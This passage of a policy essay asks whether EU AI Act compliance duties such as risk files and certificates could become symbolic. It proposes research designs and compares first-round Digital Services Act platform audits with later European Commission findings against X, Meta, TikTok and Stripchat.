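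Some companies are confused about what the law requires. A small firm that buys the wrong training course in the first months of a new law may have misunderstood its duty, and clearer guidance could fix that. Early paperwork may also be genuine preparation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that companies often change their practices in anticipation of regulation, before anyone enforces it. Confusion is less convincing as an explanation if companies keep buying the same course after the regulator has explained why it falls short.

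### What differs in the EU

American judges encountered grievance procedures only after employers had adopted them, one lawsuit at a time. The European Commission requests the AI Act's standards and reviews them before they gain legal effect, so it can reject compliance measures that are only symbolic before providers adopt them widely. This design could also make a mistake more harmful, because one lenient standard would give every provider that followed it a presumption of conformity, whereas American judges could disagree with one another.

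European authorities can also investigate without waiting for someone to sue. A judge in a discrimination case depends largely on the evidence the two sides present, but a market surveillance authority can ask for a provider's files and examine the product. New York's experience suggests that the effect of these powers will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff and are willing to use them.

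Private lawsuits are likely to matter less under the EU's AI Act than they did in the United States. The Act lets people complain to an authority but does not create its own right to damages, so anyone harmed has to sue under other laws, such as those on product liability or discrimination. European judges may therefore have fewer occasions to defer to a company's paperwork. The EU may also lack a source of pressure that seems to have worked on American employers. Complaints by campaign groups could supply some of that pressure, as they did for cookie banners.

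With fewer court cases, much of the Act's practical meaning may depend on what inspectors accept. Researchers could count how often American judges deferred by reading their opinions decades later, but when an inspector accepts a thin risk file, the only record may be a closed case that nobody outside the authority sees.

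## What evidence would show that the AI Act's duties have become symbolic

The AI Act's safety duties have become symbolic if three things are true: companies have widely adopted risk files, certificates and similar structures; these structures do little for people's safety or rights; and authorities accept them as compliance anyway. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true, so each needs its own evidence.

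| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The structures spread | Most providers of high-risk systems use much the same files, roles and certificates | Most providers do without them, or each works in its own way |
| They do little for safety or rights | Systems with the structures fail independent tests about as often as similar systems without them | Systems fail clearly less often because the provider adopted the structures |
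| Authorities accept them anyway | Inspectors or judges treat a file or certificate as proof without checking the system | They regularly test systems, and act against providers whose papers are in order |

If compliance structures spread and do little, but authorities reject them, companies waste money and the law keeps its meaning. Consent banners came fairly close to this. If authorities accept structures that work, there is little cause for concern. If a few inspectors accept a few inadequate files, that is poor enforcement, which a supervisor or a court can still correct.

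Nobody can test these claims yet for the high-risk duties, which start in December 2027. But some of the best tests need measurements from before that date, so researchers have about a year to begin.

### Tracing what a duty loses on the way

The cheapest study would compare only texts. Researchers would split an article of the Act into small units, such as who must act, whom the duty protects, what result it requires and when. For each unit, they would record whether the harmonised standard keeps it, makes it more precise, weakens it or drops it. They would then do the same for the templates that companies buy or write. Two people should code the texts separately, settle their differences, and publish how often they had agreed beforehand.

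Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The draft standard requires criteria for this judgment but sets no acceptable level of risk, and one compliance guide has a manager sign a formal acceptance. The study needs two coders because one might think the signature makes somebody accountable, while the other might think it replaces the judgment. If words about results tend to disappear between the Act and the templates while words about records survive, the compliance structures are probably drifting from the law's purpose. Templates that add tests and pass marks would be evidence against such drift.

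The coding is only a first step, because texts cannot show what engineers do. A provider's own notes would reveal more. Buscemi and colleagues recommend that providers document how they chose to evaluate compliance, whether by a numerical benchmark or by expert judgment. Those notes would show where a provider turned a legal duty into a particular test, but providers will normally keep them internal.

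### Re-testing systems that passed

To find out whether declared compliance means anything, somebody has to test the systems again without relying on the provider's file. A study could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of systems that providers have declared compliant, and a sample of similar systems that are exempt because they were on the market earlier.
2. Write down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results.
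3. Buy access as an ordinary customer would, so that the provider cannot prepare.
4. Run the tests without telling the testers which systems are which.
5. Compare each result with the provider's own threshold and with one threshold for all systems.

The last step helps distinguish an unreliable file from lenient criteria. The file is unreliable if the system fails its provider's own threshold. A system that meets that threshold but fails the common one may have an accurate file and lenient criteria.

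Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, which lets them choose a system's inputs and observe its outputs. The provider does not have to reveal its code, and the same test can be used on different products. Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test that starts by assuming the system complies. This assumption works like a legal presumption, because whoever disputes it has to produce the evidence. The AI Act's presumption of conformity puts a regulator in much the same position.

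In an invented example, a vendor declares an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women. Testers submit 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's CVs of equal quality, and the tool selects 500 men and 360 women, a ratio of 0.72. If the true ratio were 0.8, a result this low would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With 200 CVs from each group, a ratio this low would arise by chance nearly one time in five, and the testers could not fairly say that the declaration was wrong. A regulator that can afford only small tests will therefore fail to disprove many false declarations.

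Cen and Alur note that black-box tests cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. The tests also leave out the people who use the system, so a CV tool might pass in the laboratory and still do harm because recruiters never question its rankings.

### Why certified systems may only look safer

An easier study would compare systems with and without a voluntary certificate. In the hypothetical table below, researchers re-test 200 hiring tools and count the failures.

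| Provider | Certified tools that fail | Uncertified tools that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own testing team | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Has no testing team | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 18 of 100 (18%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Among providers with a testing team, certified and uncertified tools fail equally often, and the same is true among providers without one, so the certificate had no effect here. Certified tools fail less than half as often overall (bottom row) because providers with testing teams, whose tools fail less often, were more likely to apply for the certificate. This is called self-selection.

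Self-selection can also make certified tools look worse than uncertified ones even when certification reduces failures. Suppose certification lowers the failure rate from 60% to 40% for complicated tools and from 20% to 10% for simple ones. If 80 of 100 certified tools are complicated, but only 20 of 100 uncertified tools are, then 34% of the certified tools fail, compared with 28% of the uncertified ones.

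Researchers can correct for the effect of having a testing team only if they know which providers have one, and they will never know everything that makes a provider careful. A certifier with more applicants than it can handle could solve this by choosing at random whom to assess first. Researchers could then test products from both groups a year later. Certifiers may object, since the results could hurt their business.

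### Following companies as they adopt measures

A study could also compare each provider with itself over time. Researchers would recruit providers before December 2027 and visit them every year to re-test their products and record when each one appointed someone who can stop a product launch, hired an outside auditor or started a training course. Providers will adopt these measures at different times, so researchers should be able to distinguish the effect of a measure from changes that affect the whole industry.

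The research on diversity programmes at American employers worked this way but relied on interviewees' memories, whereas a study that starts now could use dated records. Other changes at the same companies could still distort its results, and the companies that agree to take part will tend to be those with little to hide. If the sample was large enough to detect a modest benefit and the study found none even among these companies, that would be fairly strong evidence that the structures do little.

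### Comparing the two starting dates

From December 2027 to August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply to hiring and the other Annex III uses but not yet to AI in products such as medical devices.

Let *A* be the failure rate of newly launched Annex III systems in a re-test, and *B* the rate for newly launched AI in products. The estimated effect of the duties is:

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before)

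If, again using invented numbers, *A* falls from 30% to 20% while *B* falls from 25% to 22%, the estimate is −10 − (−3), or a reduction of 7 percentage points. Subtracting the change in *B* removes improvements that would have happened anyway, such as those from better AI models.

This works only under several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful:

- Without the Act, both groups would have improved at the same pace. Researchers can check this partly by measuring both groups several times before December 2027.
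- Manufacturers of products do not prepare early. Many will, because they know their date, and the estimate would then be too small.
- The same test makes sense for both groups. It is hard to say what failure would mean equally for a CV tool and a surgical robot.
- Launches are not timed to avoid the duties. Vendors of weak hiring tools have a reason to launch in November 2027, while they can still escape the duties. The systems launched in the following months could look better simply because the worst had arrived early.

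Eight months is also short for products that take years to develop. The comparison may work better for practices that can change quickly and mean the same in both groups, such as testing against thresholds set in advance. That would show whether the duties changed conduct inside companies, but not whether they made anyone safer.

### Recording what authorities accept

To test the claim about acceptance, researchers can adapt the scale that Edelman and colleagues used for American judges, which runs from merely mentioning a structure to deferring to it. It would help to add two categories, one for cases where the authority checked the structure and found it adequate, and one for cases where the authority checked it and rejected it.

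Published decisions will overrepresent cases in which an authority found something wrong, so authorities would also need to release figures on the cases they closed without publishing a decision. These should include how many files they requested, how often they tested the system itself and how often the provider had to change something. The figures could show, for example, that an authority requested 500 files but tested no systems, which would be hard to defend.

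Without waiting for real cases, researchers could give inspectors a short description of an invented hiring tool with poor test results, and add a certificate to half of the descriptions at random. If inspectors who saw the certificate were much more willing to close the case, they would be giving the certificate more weight than the evidence justified. Inspectors may be more careful in an experiment than on a busy day at the office, so the real effect could be larger.

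### How audits under the Digital Services Act work

Data from another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already make one test possible. The DSA regulates online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they pose to matters such as fundamental rights and children's wellbeing (Article 34) and reduce those risks (Article 35). Every year they must also hire an independent auditor to assess their compliance (Article 37). The European Commission can itself investigate a platform, issue preliminary findings and fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

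The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Platforms have to publish the reports, so outsiders can compare an auditor's conclusions with the Commission's later findings.

The platform proposes the benchmarks for its own DSA audit. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, point out that an auditor can put remarks about those benchmarks in a "positive with comments" conclusion, so a weak benchmark is unlikely to have serious consequences for the platform. The rules on conflicts of interest also allow the firm that audits a platform's accounts to do the DSA audit.

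In the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), published at the end of 2024, auditors mostly accepted the platform's reading of the law. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY used the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook and added "management's definition" where there was one. For example, Facebook had defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts the platform's definitions assesses compliance with the platform's version of the law. BDO's audit of the social network X, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), likewise makes X responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks".

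Auditors were also cautious in assessing risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors largely checked whether platforms had documented a process. Three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature, but did not say whether the platform should already have done one. EY examined some aspects of YouTube's algorithms but expressly gave no assurance on their design, operation or monitoring.

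### What the auditors and the Commission concluded

The table compares each platform's first audit with the Commission's later position on the same or a closely related duty. It includes only selected cases.

| Platform and duty | First audit | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| X: public archive of advertisements | Complies, with advice on making it easier to search | Breach, December 2025 |
| X: no deceptive design | Insufficient controls | Breach, December 2025 |
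| AliExpress: assess and reduce risks | No opinion | Fine over illegal products, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram: assess and reduce risks | No opinion | Preliminary breach over scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| TikTok: protect minors | No opinion | Preliminary breach, July 2026 |
| Stripchat: assess risks and protect minors | Positive | Preliminary breach, March 2026 |

In three of the six cases, the auditor deliberately gave no opinion. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason. As a result, the audits often give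 no conclusion on the duties where a second opinion would be most useful.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow this policy. Its report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), criticised X for having no established process to detect manipulative designs. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission later fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark deceived users. The auditor and the Commission agreed about the duty, although FTI's summary does not mention the checkmark.

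Both FTI and the Commission noticed that X's archive of advertisements was hard to use, but they disagreed about whether X had complied. FTI, the auditor, concluded that it had, but warned that users might find the archive impractical to search and made a recommendation. The Commission found the archive insufficiently transparent and unreliably accessible, treated this as a breach, and imposed a fine.

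X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on risk and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on ten provisions under investigation, including all three that the Commission found, a few months later, X had breached. Both firms' overall opinions were "negative", FTI's because it found faults and BDO's only because it could not assess those ten provisions. A researcher who coded only the overall opinions would see no change between the two years.

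The clearest disagreement between an auditor and the Commission concerns Stripchat, a pornographic website. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) lists it as the only one of 23 services with a fully positive result. KPMG inferred that result from the auditor's conclusions on individual articles. In March 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Stripchat had assessed the risks to minors poorly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found Stripchat in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the assessment gave too much weight to business concerns and too little to the risks to society. Stripchat can still contest the finding, but if the Commission confirms it, an auditor will have approved a clear case of managerialization.

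### What the comparison says about the three claims

The audits spread because the law requires them, so the first claim is true here almost by definition. It is much harder to say whether they improve platforms. KPMG, which audits platforms under the DSA, reports that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have become more compliant or better at documenting what they do, or their auditors may have become more lenient.

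Wikipedia's results are a reason for caution. It was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of them in the second, even though the auditor was the same. Its conduct probably did not change that much in a year. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's method, which applies an auditor's conclusion on a whole article to every duty within it.

Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram are more direct evidence that the paperwork did little. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta identified this risk in its first four annual assessments and that the risk remained largely unchanged. Meta may still rebut this, but recording a risk every year without reducing it is close to symbolic compliance.

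The claim that authorities accept the structures anyway fails in these six cases. The Commission investigated for itself and did not treat a positive or missing opinion as decisive. But the comparison can only include duties the Commission chose to investigate. By January 2026 it had opened 15 investigations, while auditors had reached hundreds of positive conclusions that no authority is known to have re-examined. Rechecking a random sample of these conclusions, much as engineers rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat, would show how often they are wrong.

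Settlements also leave gaps in the evidence. The Commission accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and handling complaints, which were among the duties EY had skipped, so there may never be a formal finding on them to compare with an audit. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission also approved X's plan for correcting its violations. It will be worth recording whether officials now test the archive of advertisements themselves or rely on X's account of it.

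All this evidence comes from observed conduct under the DSA and applies to the AI Act only by analogy. But the two laws are starting to overlap. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, so an AI product should soon have public DSA audits.

### Who will be able to see the evidence

Researchers could compare auditors with the Commission because the DSA requires platforms to publish their audits. The AI Act has no such requirement for conformity assessments. Buscemi and colleagues list the main information channels under the Act, including registration in an EU database, monitoring after the sale and reports of serious incidents. Most of these channels send information to authorities rather than the public. Their table describes the law's design, since almost none of this material exists yet.

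| Evidence | Who holds it | Public? | Who else could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of Annex III systems, with the declaration of conformity | EU database | Mostly, apart from areas such as policing and migration | Authorities, for the closed part |
| Risk file, acceptance criteria and test results | Provider | No | Market surveillance authorities, a notified body if there is one, courts in a lawsuit |
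| Certificates that a notified body refused | Notified body and the authority that supervises it | No | Other notified bodies |
| Reports of serious incidents | Provider and authorities | No | The Commission |
| Logs of how a system was used | Provider or deployer | No | Market surveillance authorities |
| How often staff overruled the system | Deployer, if it keeps count | No | Researchers, if the deployer agrees |

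The database will help researchers draw a random sample, but it does not cover AI in products such as medical devices, so those who want to compare the two starting dates will have to find those systems some other way. The AI Act also gives researchers no right similar to the one in the DSA, which lets approved researchers request data from platforms. They can buy access to a hiring tool and test it from outside, but to learn why its provider chose 0.8 they will need the provider's consent or an authority's cooperation. Authorities could help without exposing trade secrets by publishing counts, such as how many risk files set a numerical threshold and how many systems failed a re-test.

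Some of the evidence will also disappear. When Gerchick and colleagues collected New York's bias audits, they noticed that employers and auditors were overwriting old reports by posting new ones at the same web addresses. One report vanished before the team had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out. Under the AI Act, companies generally have to keep a system's logs for only six months, so a researcher studying a harmful decision a year later may find that nobody can reconstruct it.
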